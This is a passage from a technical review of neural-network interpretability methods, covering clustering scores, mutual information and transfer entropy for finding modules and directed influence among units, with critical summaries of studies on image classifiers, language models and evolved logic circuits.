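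Dropout also increased clustering in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which grouped neurons by the sizes of the weights connecting them. The paper calculates the fraction of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group, and adds these fractions over 12 groups. A total near 0 means the groups are almost separate. Before training, fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so on average about 86% of a group's connection weight led outside it.

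One of the paper's experiments used tasks that should favour particular structures. Each image contained two digits squeezed side by side. In one task, both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other, the digits were chosen separately, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task should favour networks that process the two halves separately before combining them. Networks trained on it were more clustered relative to shuffled copies of their own weights, but not in absolute terms. This gives some support to the idea that separate subtasks produce clusters, though we can't determine from a score for the whole network which neurons handled which half.

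Larger networks gave mixed results. Well-known image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. But for a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, this was usually true only if training had included both dropout and pruning, which removes weak connections. The method can also give trivial divisions a near-perfect score. This happened in some networks because a few small groups of neurons were practically disconnected from the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks.

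An earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), compared each pruned network with 320 shuffled copies. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was more clustered than all its copies, as were two thirds of those trained on MNIST. Only one in ten of the CIFAR-10 networks was more clustered than all its copies, and half were less clustered than all of theirs. The paper describes even the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

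Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, removed clusters to test whether a network needs them, which none of the comparisons above does. Their method, InnerSightNet, puts units of a layer in the same community if they have similar patterns of connections to the layers before and after. The connections come from the weights in fully connected layers, and in convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, they come from comparing the filters' outputs. The method tries up to 20 communities per layer and keeps the number that scores best on a measure called $Q$, which combines several kinds of similarity and is different from the modularity score of the same name.

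In a digit classifier, silencing one community of units in the first hidden layer reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 32.57%, compared with 5.37% for the digit 1 and 5.72% for the digit 2. This uneven loss is better evidence of specialisation than a high clustering score, because silencing a community that carried only general information about the image would have reduced accuracy more evenly across digits.

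Removing one group at a time can be misleading, as a second network shows. It distinguished cats from dogs with 98.7% accuracy. In its second convolutional layer, silencing one community of 14 filters lowered accuracy to 94.2%, and silencing another of 3 filters lowered it to 98.1%. Silencing both lowered it to 69.9%, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Lan and colleagues conclude that the communities carry complementary information. The result could also mean that the two communities can partly replace each other, since accuracy would then fall sharply only when both were silenced.

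The number of silenced filters can't explain the damage, because silencing the 47 filters in the layer's remaining community left accuracy unchanged. But those filters may have been nearly inactive, so a stricter control would silence random sets of equally active filters.

Lan and colleagues also compared their communities with clusters from three other methods, including the method of *Clusterability in Neural Networks* and one by Hod and colleagues that links clusters of neurons to understandable subtasks. For each method, they kept only the filters it identified as important in the cat-and-dog network. InnerSightNet kept 70 of the 224 filters and reached 93.6% accuracy. Hod and colleagues' method kept 81 and reached 93.5%, while the weight-based clusters kept 105 and reached 94.2%. These results are so close that they give little reason to think only one method found the network's real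 divisions.

### Groups in language models

Language models have far more units, and researchers have mostly grouped them with methods that don't need a score for every pair. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) borrowed independent component analysis from brain imaging. It treats the recorded activity as a mixture of a few independent signals and estimates how strongly each neuron expresses each signal. The neurons that express a given signal most strongly form a "functional network".

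They applied the method to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. They treated each output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks as a neuron. The MLP block is the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately after the attention heads. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these outputs. The ten functional networks they found for a news-sorting task had 15 to 72 neurons each.

Silencing all ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the neurons, reduced GPT-2's accuracy on news sorting from 86% to 56%. Silencing a random 15% of the neurons reduced it only to 85%. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, silencing the networks reduced accuracy from 92% to 54%, close to guessing, while silencing the random neurons reduced it only to 91%.

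The effect varied between individual networks. Silencing one network of 15 neurons lowered news-sorting accuracy to 68%, but silencing another of the same size left it at 85%. For six of the ten networks, silencing reduced accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points each. Belonging to a functional network therefore didn't make a neuron important, and most of the lost accuracy came from silencing a few of the networks.

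The random neurons control for how many neurons are silenced, but not for how active they are. A neuron can express a signal strongly just because its output varies widely, and silencing it may disturb everything downstream. The results for the two larger models fit this kind of general damage. With ten functional networks silenced, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to zero on five of seven tests. Guessing would score well above zero on multiple-choice tests, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. Liu and colleagues report that it lost much of its ability to produce coherent text. The damage shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't identify a separate function for each group.

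They also did the reverse experiment, keeping the neurons in the functional networks and silencing all the others. With 830 neurons, 9% of the total, GPT-2 sorted news with 85% accuracy. They varied the number of signals the method had to find, and increasing it didn't always help. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the method selected 2,109 neurons with 256 signals, and accuracy was 78%. With 512 signals, it selected only 1,409 neurons, and accuracy fell to 61%.

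Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, asked whether groups inside a model correspond to cognitive skills such as planning or working memory. Their units were whole weight matrices, which the paper calls modules, in Llama 2 and two related models. They used ChatGPT to label the skills needed for questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they removed the least important weights and recorded how many remained in each matrix. Two matrices were strongly linked if they were important for the same skills. The Louvain algorithm then divided the matrices into communities, and a parallel analysis divided the skills.

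The communities of matrices had different mixtures of skills. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers used the skills to calculate the links. The communities of skills didn't match the categories that cognitive scientists use, such as memory or language. The agreement was between about −0.05 and 0.08, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

They then trained selected parts of each model further on datasets that matched a community's skills. Training only the matching community changed the weights more than training a random set of matrices of the same size, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the matrices gave the best accuracy. If a community were responsible for its skills, training it should have been more effective than training a random set. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are widely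 distributed, with only weak localization.

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons and texts at the same time in three Qwen2.5 models. Their algorithm pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts that strongly activate them, and favours groups of similar size. It moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group gives the best overall score, and stops when no move improves the score.

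To test the groups, the researchers averaged each group's activity and used the averages to predict a text's category, such as mathematics or translation. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups found by k-means clustering. The averages therefore carry information about the category, but this doesn't establish that the model uses the groups separately. The algorithm also assigns every neuron to exactly one group and always produces the number of groups the researchers ask for, so it would divide up even a network with no modules.

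None of these studies measured mutual information between the activities of units. They used several other methods:

| Study | Basis for grouping units | Test of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Covariance of activity; effects of small changes | Comparison with untrained networks |
| *Clusterability in Neural Networks* | Size of connecting weights | Comparison with shuffled weights |
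| Lan and colleagues | Similar patterns of connections | Silencing each group |
| Liu and colleagues | Independent component analysis | Silencing groups or random neurons |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Importance for the same skills | Further training of groups or random sets |
| Yu and colleagues | Strong activity on the same texts | Predicting the category of a text |

The Gaussian formula can convert only the covariances in the first row to bits, and only after they are corrected to correlations. The other results are evidence about whether neural networks contain modules, but not about how well mutual information would find them.

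### From a cluster to a module

In a standard feedforward network, the units within a layer have no connections to one another, so all the information they share comes from their common input. For example, suppose two units each copy the same black-or-white pixel, and each is independently wrong 10% of the time. If black and white are equally common, the units share 0.32 bits. A large set of such units would form a dense cluster, even though none of them affects the others and the next layer may use them for different purposes.

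Conditioning on the input would remove this shared information, but in a deterministic network it would remove all other shared information too. Conditioning on the image's class, like shuffling within a class, still leaves dependence due to other image properties, such as brightness.

The groups also depend on the rest of the network. Suppose A and B are identical fair coins, as are C and D, and A and B each share 0.1 bits with each of C and D. If these four units are the whole network, $Q$ is highest when they are split into two pairs. If we add five unrelated pairs of identical coins, $Q$ becomes slightly higher when A, B, C and D form a single group (0.804 instead of 0.802). The additional pairs increase the total link weight, which lowers the expected weight between the two original pairs, so the weight of the weak links now exceeds it.

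Many programs have a resolution setting that multiplies the expected share. Raising it from 1 to 1.1 separates the two pairs again, but the data don't determine which setting is right. Bhandari and colleagues ran the Louvain algorithm at several resolutions and combined the results. Yu and colleagues found a single programming group when they asked for 10 groups, but separate groups for debugging and software systems when they asked for 20. They interpret this split as a hierarchy of functions. Dividing the data further would produce smaller groups whether or not a hierarchy existed, so evidence for one would have to come from elsewhere, such as finding that silencing each smaller group has a different effect.

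The choice of texts can also change the groups. Liu and colleagues made ten reference networks for each model from one set of texts and searched for them in another. In Qwen2.5-3B, one reference network appeared at least 55 times in each of four kinds of text, while another appeared 64 times in computer code and never in news, encyclopedia articles or mathematics. The second network may be specialized for code, but a study that used only news would have missed it.

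In ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models, Liu and colleagues found only 19 matches across all ten reference networks. In GPT-2, a single reference network had 208 matches in encyclopedia articles alone. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten networks are too few to describe them. The groups might also just be less stable. The standard for a match was low, since two networks of 30 neurons each would match if they shared 11.

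Pairwise scores also miss groups like the XOR triple, whatever the resolution or the data. They favour near-copies, which have the strongest links. Silencing one unit in such a group may have no effect, even if the network depends on the group as a whole.

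## Transfer entropy: measuring directed influence between units

Mutual information can put two units in the same group, but it doesn't show which one influences the other. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000 to measure the direction of influence. It is based on the idea that if X influences Y, X's past should help predict Y's present.

### The definition

The transfer entropy from X to Y is a conditional mutual information:

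$$TE_{X\to Y} = I(Y_t;\; X_{t-l},\dots,X_{t-1} \mid Y_{t-k},\dots,Y_{t-1}).$$

Here $Y_t$ is the target's present value, $k$ is the number of past steps taken from the target, and $l$ is the number taken from the source. Written as a difference between two entropies, it is

$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_t \mid Y\text{'s past}) - H(Y_t \mid Y\text{'s past},\, X\text{'s past}).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the target given its own past. The second is the uncertainty about the target given the source's past as well.

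Suppose X is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step, and Y copies X's previous value with a 10% error rate. Y's own past doesn't help predict Y, so the first term is 1 bit. X's previous value predicts Y correctly 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 0.53 bits. In the other direction it is 0, because nothing in Y's past helps predict the next toss. The mutual information between X and Y at the same step is also 0, because Y depends on the previous toss, not the current one.

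Conditioning on the target's own past matters when the units' activity is periodic. If X and Y both alternate between 0 and 1, X's last value predicts Y perfectly, so the mutual information between X and Y at a delay of one step is 1 bit. But Y's last value predicts Y just as well, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 0.

The history has to be long enough for this to work. Suppose Y repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 1 and X copies Y one step later. With $k=1$, Y's last value leaves one bit of uncertainty about its next value, because a 0 is followed by another 0 half the time. X's last value removes that uncertainty, because it equals Y's value two steps before the one being predicted. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, although all the influence runs from Y to X. With $k=2$, the false transfer disappears, but so does the true one, because X's own past now predicts X completely.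 Transfer entropy measures how much the source's past improves the prediction of the target, so it can't detect an influence on a unit that is already perfectly predictable from its own past.

The source may also take several steps to affect the target. If Y copies the coin toss from three steps back, a source history of one step gives a transfer entropy of 0. Researchers can lengthen the history, or test one delay at a time and keep the highest score. As with $Q$, they need to run the same search on the shuffled data used for comparison.

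Long histories require a lot of data. With binary units and $k=l=5$, there are 2,048 combinations of past and present values. For two unrelated units recorded over 10,000 steps, the usual bias formula then gives a spurious transfer entropy of about 0.07 bits, compared with 0.0001 bits when $k=l=1$.

Transfer entropy can also group units into different modules than mutual information does. Two units that always have the same value share as much mutual information as they can, but the transfer entropy between them is 0 in both directions, because neither unit's past helps predict the other beyond what the other's own past already provides. The near-copies that dominate a map of mutual information can therefore be unconnected on a map of transfer entropy.

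### Why other units matter

Let Z be a unit that takes a new random bit at every step. X copies Z after one step, and Y copies Z after two. Y's present value always equals X's previous value, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit. But X has no influence on Y, so silencing X would not change Y.

Conditional transfer entropy removes this kind of error by adding Z's past to what the observer already knows:

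$$TE_{X\to Y\mid Z} = I(Y_t;\; X\text{'s past} \mid Y\text{'s past},\, Z\text{'s past}).$$

Z's value from two steps back determines Y, so X's past adds no information and the score falls to 0. The history taken from Z must cover both steps, because with only one the false bit remains. The same conditioning also removes indirect influence from the score. If A drives B and B drives C, A's past helps predict C two steps later, but adds nothing once B's past is included.

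Multivariate transfer entropy extends transfer entropy to many units. The simplest version conditions each pair on every other unit in the network, which soon becomes impractical. Even with 20 binary units and one step of history, there are about 2 million combinations of the units' past values and the target's present value. A common alternative builds a set of sources for each target. It starts with the target's own past, repeatedly adds the source that most improves the prediction, and stops when no remaining source does better than shuffled data. Some researchers also use the term for the information that a group of sources jointly sends to one target.

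Conditioning can also hide a real influence. If X drives Y and W is an exact copy of X, then X's past adds no information about Y beyond what W's past provides, and vice versa, so both X and W score 0. This could be a serious problem in networks trained with dropout, if dropout creates near-copies as Lange and colleagues suggest. Conditioning can also raise a score, as when a target computes the XOR of two sources.

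In brain recordings, the driver is often a cell that nobody recorded. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but they still have to treat the network's input as a possible driver, because it affects many units at once.

### The link with Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger proposed a similar test long before Schreiber. In Granger's test, X causes Y, in a predictive sense, if X's past improves a forecast of Y that already uses all other available information. In the usual version, researchers fit one linear regression that predicts Y from its own past and a second that adds X's past. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first regression's error variance to the second's.

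Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in 2009 that, for Gaussian variables, the Granger score is exactly twice the transfer entropy in nats. If adding X's past halves the error variance, the Granger score is 0.69 and the transfer entropy is 0.35 nats, or 0.5 bits. Granger's regressions can therefore serve as an estimator of transfer entropy for Gaussian data, as Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter point out in *TREET* (2024). They require much less computation than an estimator that makes no assumption about the distribution, but they can miss non-linear influence. For example, a linear regression does not detect X's influence if Y depends on the square of X's last value and X is symmetric around zero.

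The equivalence also shows that transfer entropy measures causation only in the sense that observing a source helps to predict the target, not in the sense that changing the source would change the target. Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) draw this distinction in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, and add that Granger himself came to prefer the phrase "temporally related".

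### From scores to a directed map

For $n$ units, the scores fill a table with $n(n-1)$ entries, because each pair now has two. Community detection works on this table after a small change to the modularity score:

$$Q = \sum_c \left(e_c - a_c^{\text{out}}\, a_c^{\text{in}}\right).$$

As before, $e_c$ is the share of link weight inside group $c$. The expected share is now the group's share of all outgoing weight multiplied by its share of all incoming weight.

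Groups based on transfer entropy can be quite different from those based on mutual information. Mutual information can easily group units within one layer, but a map of true influence in a feedforward network would have no links within a layer, so its modules would be pathways through several layers.

Adding up the table's entries for what a unit sends to all the others identifies the hubs that influence many units, and adding up what each unit receives identifies those that collect information. Subtracting the incoming total from the outgoing total suggests an order of processing. Suppose A is a new random bit at each step, B copies A after one step, and C copies B after one more. With one step of history, A sends 1 bit to B, B sends 1 bit to C, and all other transfers are 0. The differences are +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, which is the correct order. The differences can't order units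 that feed back to each other equally, because the two transfers cancel. A unit can also look like a hub only because it responds to a common driver earlier than other units do.

### Evolved agents that catch and avoid

Transfer entropy applies most naturally to recurrent networks, because their units have past states. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, used very small recurrent networks to control simulated agents. Each agent had to move sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. Seven sensory neurons fed into one to six interconnected spiking neurons, which drove two motors. The researchers set the connection strengths and other parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which they ran 100 times for each network size. Two spiking neurons were enough to do the task.

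Each spiking neuron's time series was a string of 0s and 1s recording whether it fired at each step. For every pair of neurons, the researchers calculated transfer entropy over a range of delays and kept the peak. They did this for each of 24 trials with circles and 24 with lines, which gave each agent 48 directed maps, called effective networks.

For the best agent with three spiking neurons, a clustering algorithm perfectly separated the circle maps from the line maps. The wiring was the same in every trial, so the maps contained information that the wiring did not. One neuron explains much of the difference. It stayed silent while the agent avoided lines and fired when the agent made its final adjustments under a circle.

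The clusters here are groups of trials, not neurons, so they don't divide the network into modules. They are evidence that the same units can interact differently in different tasks. To measure this, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo found the smallest number of clusters that separated the two tasks, divided it by 48, and subtracted the result from 1. Every agent with the highest possible score performed well, and the score correlated with performance for all network sizes. But some agents performed well with scores as low as 0, so separate effective networks were not necessary for success. The researchers claim only that the score and performance are correlated.

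Their formula conditions on the target's previous value but not on the sensors, which feed all the spiking neurons. Some of the measured transfer could therefore come from this shared input. Circles and lines stimulate the sensors differently, so the maps might differ between tasks even if the neurons influenced one another the same way in both.

### Feedback connections in an image classifier

In *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017) trained AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They then used transfer entropy to decide where to add weak connections from later layers back to earlier ones.

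They set each unit to 1 if its activation was above 0.001 and to 0 otherwise. Each unit's time series was its responses to successive images of the same class. They calculated the transfer entropy from each unit to the units downstream of it, conditioning on the layers in between, and averaged the results over the ten classes. They added a feedback connection between two units if the transfer entropy was *below* a threshold. The connection's strength depended only on how many layers it crossed, and never exceeded the smallest weight in the original network.

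Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.62% without further training and stayed near this level over a wide range of thresholds. The placement of the feedback mattered. Giving all the feedback weights the same small value raised accuracy only to 87.1%, adding the extra weight to the forward connections raised it to 88.0%, and shuffling the feedback weights lowered it to 18.3%.

It is much less clear that transfer entropy was the reason. AlexNet is a feedforward classifier, so the order of the images is not a real time axis. If the images come in no particular order, the true transfer entropy is zero for every pair. Herzog and colleagues report a mean of 0.8, so it is hard to know what their numbers measure. They also note that distant layers tend to have lower values, so their rule favours long connections. A useful control would choose connections by distance alone.

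The accuracy figure also has a problem. According to their description, they calculated transfer entropy on the complete data set, sorted by label, so the test images and their correct labels would have helped determine the connections. This could have inflated the result.

A later study by Herzog's group, which Moldovan and colleagues summarise, limited feedback connections to 3.5% of all connections and adjusted their strengths with a genetic algorithm. It also reported better classification.

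### Transfer entropy during training

Moldovan and colleagues first used transfer entropy to speed up training. In simple feedforward networks, they used it to scale the gradients, which determine how much each weight changes after an error, and reported shorter training times and greater stability. In convolutional networks, they applied it only periodically and reached the desired accuracy in fewer epochs (passes through the training data). These results suggest that transfer entropy can be a useful training signal, but they don't show which units work together.

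In 2024 they returned to the information plane and the dispute over compression, and proposed replacing mutual information with transfer entropy between neighbouring layers. Each training example added one entry to a unit's time series, again reduced to 0 or 1. In networks with one hidden layer, the cut-off was the 95th percentile of the activations, so about one value in twenty was a 1. A unit that is 1 only 5% of the time has an entropy of 0.29 bits, and the transfer entropy to that unit can't exceed this.

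Transfer entropy fell within each epoch and from earlier epochs to later ones. It was highest in the last layers. Moldovan and colleagues interpret the quick early fall as the fitting phase and the steadier period that follows as compression. In a small network trained on the Iris data set, accuracy reached 97% within 10 epochs, and the average transfer entropy hardly varied over 200 epochs of training.

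Unlike Herzog and colleagues' trained classifier, a network in training has a kind of memory, because each example changes the weights that process later ones. The order of the examples therefore matters somewhat. But one example normally changes the weights very little, and shuffling the examples in each epoch removes any other regular order, so the dependence between one entry and the next should mostly be weak.

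Sampling error could also explain part of the fall. In the networks with one hidden layer, the researchers recalculated transfer entropy after each example. If each calculation used all the examples so far in that epoch, the upward bias from having few samples would have shrunk as the epoch went on. For two unrelated binary units, this bias is roughly 0.07 bits after 20 examples and 0.007 after 200. The curve would fall in every epoch even if the network learned nothing. The bias wouldn't explain why later epochs had lower values. Repeating the calculation on shuffled activations would show how much of the fall within an epoch comes from this bias.

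### Attention as truncated transfer entropy

Language models produce a sequence, so they have a time axis. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, argues that they already compute something close to transfer entropy. Bai starts from directed information, which adds up, over a whole sequence, what a source's history contributes to each new value of a target. Transfer entropy is similar to one term of this sum, with the history limited to a fixed number of steps. A transformer also predicts each token from a limited history, its context window. Bai therefore describes causal attention, in which each token draws only on itself and earlier ones, as computing a truncated transfer entropy. On this view, a longer window brings the model closer to the full directed information.

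The comparison is partly right, because calculating transfer entropy requires the probability of the next value given the past, and a language model is trained to estimate this probability for tokens. But transfer entropy is the difference between two predictions, one with the source and one without it. A normal run of the model makes only the one with the source. Attention weights can't replace this difference, because a head may attend strongly to a token whose removal would leave the prediction unchanged. Bai offers a theoretical argument without measurements. His sources and targets are stretches of text, so even if he is right, his argument wouldn't tell us which heads influence which.

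*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) introduces semantic transfer entropy, which uses a language model to measure influence between speakers in a conversation. It compares the probability the model assigns to one person's message when the model can attend to another person's earlier messages with the probability when a mask prevents this. If the probability is 1/8 with the earlier messages and 1/32 without them, those messages contribute 2 bits. The mask blocks only the direct route, so information can still arrive through a third person's reply.

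TREET also uses transformers to estimate the transfer entropy from X to Y. Luxembourg and colleagues train one to assess how well Y's past predicts its present, and another to assess how well the pasts of X and Y together predict it. Both are critics like the one in MINE, and the difference between their scores is the estimate. The researchers prove that this estimate converges to the true value as the amount of data grows, provided that the statistics of the two series don't change over time.

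TREET was tested on simulated communication channels, where theory gives the correct transfer entropy. In one channel, the noise depended on its own value from 100 steps earlier. With a history of 130 steps, TREET's estimate was off by 5.0%. With 90 steps, too few to reach the earlier noise, it was off by 26.9%. An earlier estimator based on a recurrent network was off by 17.8% with 130 steps and 15.3% with 90. In recordings from a patient with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing, TREET found more transfer from breathing to heart rate than the reverse, as expected.

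None of these tests involved units of a neural network, and a full map would take a lot of computation, since each directed pair needs a newly trained critic. The difference between two estimates can also be too high or too low, because the two critics can fall short of their best scores by different amounts.

### Inside a language model

As of late 2026, almost no one appears to have measured transfer entropy between the heads or neurons of a language model. The closest measurement is in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which records the activity of attention heads while a model generates text and calculates time-delayed mutual information for each pair. From these scores, it concludes that heads in the middle layers tend to combine information, while heads in the outer layers more often preserve it. Unlike transfer entropy, time-delayed mutual information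 doesn't subtract what the target's own past already predicts, so two heads with the same rhythm can score highly without affecting each other.

Calculating transfer entropy instead would solve that problem, but the heads would still have a common driver, because they all process the same text. A change of topic could affect one head a few tokens before another. Conditioning on the whole text would reduce every transfer entropy to zero, because the network is deterministic. Researchers would have to condition on only part of the text's content, such as its topic, and the map would depend on which part they chose.

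Schreiber's definition also misses influence between layers within a single token, because it uses only the source's past. Luxembourg and colleagues' version includes the source's present value, so it could detect an earlier layer's immediate effect on a later one. But it would also give a positive score from the later layer to the earlier one, since the two present values predict each other equally well. Researchers would then have to determine the direction from the order of the layers, which they already know from the model's design.

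## Testing transfer entropy on circuits whose wiring is known

Nobody has a list of which attention heads in a language model influence which others, so researchers can't check whether a transfer entropy map of those heads is correct. They have instead tested the measure on systems with known wiring, from single logic gates to simulated networks of neurons. A related test used an old microprocessor.

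### Errors in single logic gates

In 2016, Ryan James, Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield argued that transfer entropy can miss an influence, exaggerate one, or attribute it to the wrong source, and gave two examples based on XOR. *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) traces the problem to the measure's failure to distinguish relationships between two variables from relationships among several.

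Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, extended the analysis to all 16 logic gates with two inputs. Each gate reads two independent fair bits, X and Y, and sets a third, Z, one step later. In a second version, with feedback, the inputs are Y and Z's own previous value. Three of the gates show the pattern:

| Gate | Entropy of Z | From X | From Y | With feedback: from Y | With feedback: from Z's past |
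|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*All values in bits. The copy gate copies X in the first version and Y in the second.*

Transfer entropy reads the copy gate correctly. The input that Z copies gets the full bit, and the other input gets nothing.

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs, X and Y, are 1. This happens a quarter of the time, so the output Z has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Z is always 0 when X is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X is 1. Knowing X therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and removes 0.31, as does knowing Y. The two scores add up to 0.62 bits, and the remaining 0.19 bits appear only when both inputs are known. Seven other gates, including OR, have the same shortfall.

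For XOR, both scores are 0, so a map would show Z with no sources. With feedback, transfer entropy assigns the full bit to Y and nothing to Z's past, although Z's next value depends equally on both. This misattributes the influence and also exaggerates it, because Y alone doesn't help predict Z. The copy gate has the same scores in the feedback version, so transfer entropy can't distinguish a unit that repeats its input from one that combines the input with its own state.

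Conditioning on the other input solves only part of the problem, because the resulting scores can't be read as shares of a total. In the version without feedback, conditional transfer entropy gives each XOR input 1 bit, so both links appear on the map, but the scores add up to 2 bits, twice the entropy of the output. For AND, each input gets 0.5 bits, and the total of 1 bit again exceeds the output's entropy of 0.81 bits.

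Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the problem to Shannon's mutual information, not to Schreiber's formula. Because mutual information relates two variables at a time, they think any directed measure built from it will have the same problem.

A hidden unit that applies tanh or ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs can't compute XOR, the worst case, in one step, because these functions never decrease as the sum rises. It can compute something close to AND or OR, which hide only part of the influence. Several units together can still compute XOR over two or more steps. This limit doesn't apply to attention heads, because they multiply signals together.

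### Evolved circuits for seeing and hearing

These errors matter more if working circuits use such gates often. To find out how often they do, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved "Markov Brains", small networks of on/off neurons connected by two-input logic gates. A genome encodes the wiring and the type of each gate. They evolved 100 populations for each of two tasks over 10,000 generations and kept one of the best circuits from each population.

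In the motion task, two neighbouring sensors receive a pattern at two successive steps, and the circuit has to report movement in one direction, movement in the other, or no movement. In the sound task, a signal reaches two "ears" at slightly different times, and the circuit has to identify which of five directions it came from. Evolution produced a perfect circuit in 98 of the 100 motion runs and 71 of the 100 sound runs. The researchers then removed each gate in turn and counted it as essential if performance dropped.

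| Average per perfect circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Essential gates | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Information flow measured correctly | 3.31 bits | 3.95 bits |
| Information flow measured wrongly | 1.33 bits | 2.39 bits |
| Real links found | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| Hit rate | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False links | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |

The figures in bits come from the table of gates, not from recordings. They imply that transfer entropy gets at least 29% of the flow wrong in the motion circuits and at least 38% in the sound circuits. These are minimums because they leave out problems such as common drivers and small samples.

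For the other figures, the researchers recorded every neuron through every possible trial and calculated transfer entropy for every pair. They compared the results with a map of true influence. To build the map, they listed the neurons that feed each gate and the neuron it writes to, leaving out gates whose output never changes. Several gates can write to the same neuron, so a neuron connected to it may have no effect on it. They therefore calculated each neuron's next state for all 65,536 possible states of the 16 neurons and removed any source that never changed the result.

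The measure detected more false links than real ones, even though its false-alarm rates look low, because most possible links don't exist. Sixteen neurons have 256 possible links, including each neuron's influence on itself. The reported rates imply that a motion circuit has about 19 real links and 237 absent ones. The measure found 70% of the real links, or about 13, and wrongly detected 6.4% of the absent ones, or about 15. So about 46% of the detected links were real in the motion circuits, and about 38% in the sound circuits. At the same rates, this proportion would be lower in a larger network, unless each neuron also had more real sources.

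The conditions were better than any brain recording allows. The neurons were noiseless, the researchers recorded all of them, and each state depended only on the previous one, so a history of one step was the right choice. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed links to gates that hide information, such as XOR. Some of the false links ran backwards, from a neuron to one that influences it, which they say can happen when periodic signals match by chance.

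The researchers counted any score above zero as a link, which probably increased the number of false links. They also tried higher thresholds, which exclude some real links along with false ones, but didn't compare each score with scores from shuffled recordings. With only 16 input patterns in the motion task, two neurons could easily be related by coincidence. The shuffled comparison might have removed some of these false links, but it couldn't have recovered real links that scored zero.

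### When the pairwise measure works

The same pairwise measure recovered the wiring almost perfectly in another test. Tian, Zhou and Cai (2019), in *Digital System Reconstruction by Pairwise Transfer Entropy*, simulated 100 neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard model of how a nerve cell fires. Each possible link had a 25% chance of existing. They recorded only whether each neuron fired in each half-millisecond, calculated transfer entropy with a history of one step, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the scores into high and low. The inferred wiring was 100% accurate, and still 99.7% accurate after they shifted the spike times at random by up to 2 milliseconds. Accuracy was 98.7% and 100% in two other kinds of simulated network. For comparison, a map with no links would have been about 75% accurate.

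This is because the neurons affect one another only weakly. A neuron needs more than ten incoming spikes at once to fire, so a single spike raises the probability of firing by only about 0.01. An indirect influence through one intermediate neuron changes it by about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Transfer entropy is roughly proportional to the square of this change, so the indirect score is about 10,000 times smaller than the direct one. The short time bins also help because they make nearly every entry 0, so a neuron's recent past contains little information about its present, and one step of history is enough.

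In the evolved circuits, two inputs often determine a neuron's state completely, and an indirect influence can be as strong as a direct one. Trained networks fall between these circuits and the simulated neurons. A hidden unit usually adds up many inputs, as the simulated neurons do, but its weights vary widely. Tian and colleagues warn that their method can fail when connection strengths vary, because a strong indirect influence may then score higher than a weak direct one. Hidden units also have continuous values, which can carry more memory than spikes. The simulated neurons' voltages, unlike their spikes, stayed correlated with their own past for over 10 milliseconds, which is too long for a one-step history to capture.

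### How the surrounding wiring changes a score

Even when transfer entropy finds the right links, a link's score doesn't depend only on its strength. In *Deriving pairwise transfer entropy from network structure and motifs*, Novelli, Atay and colleagues (2020) derived the relationship between the score and the network's structure for a simple linear network. At each step, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the previous values of the units connected to it, plus random noise with a variance of 1.

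The simplest case shows the main effect. Suppose X influences Y with weight $c$, there is no feedback, and all the other inputs are independent noise. Let $s$ be the sum of the squared weights of X's inputs, and $r$ the sum of the squared weights of Y's other inputs. Then

$$TE_{X\to Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{c^2(1+s)}{1+r}\right).$$

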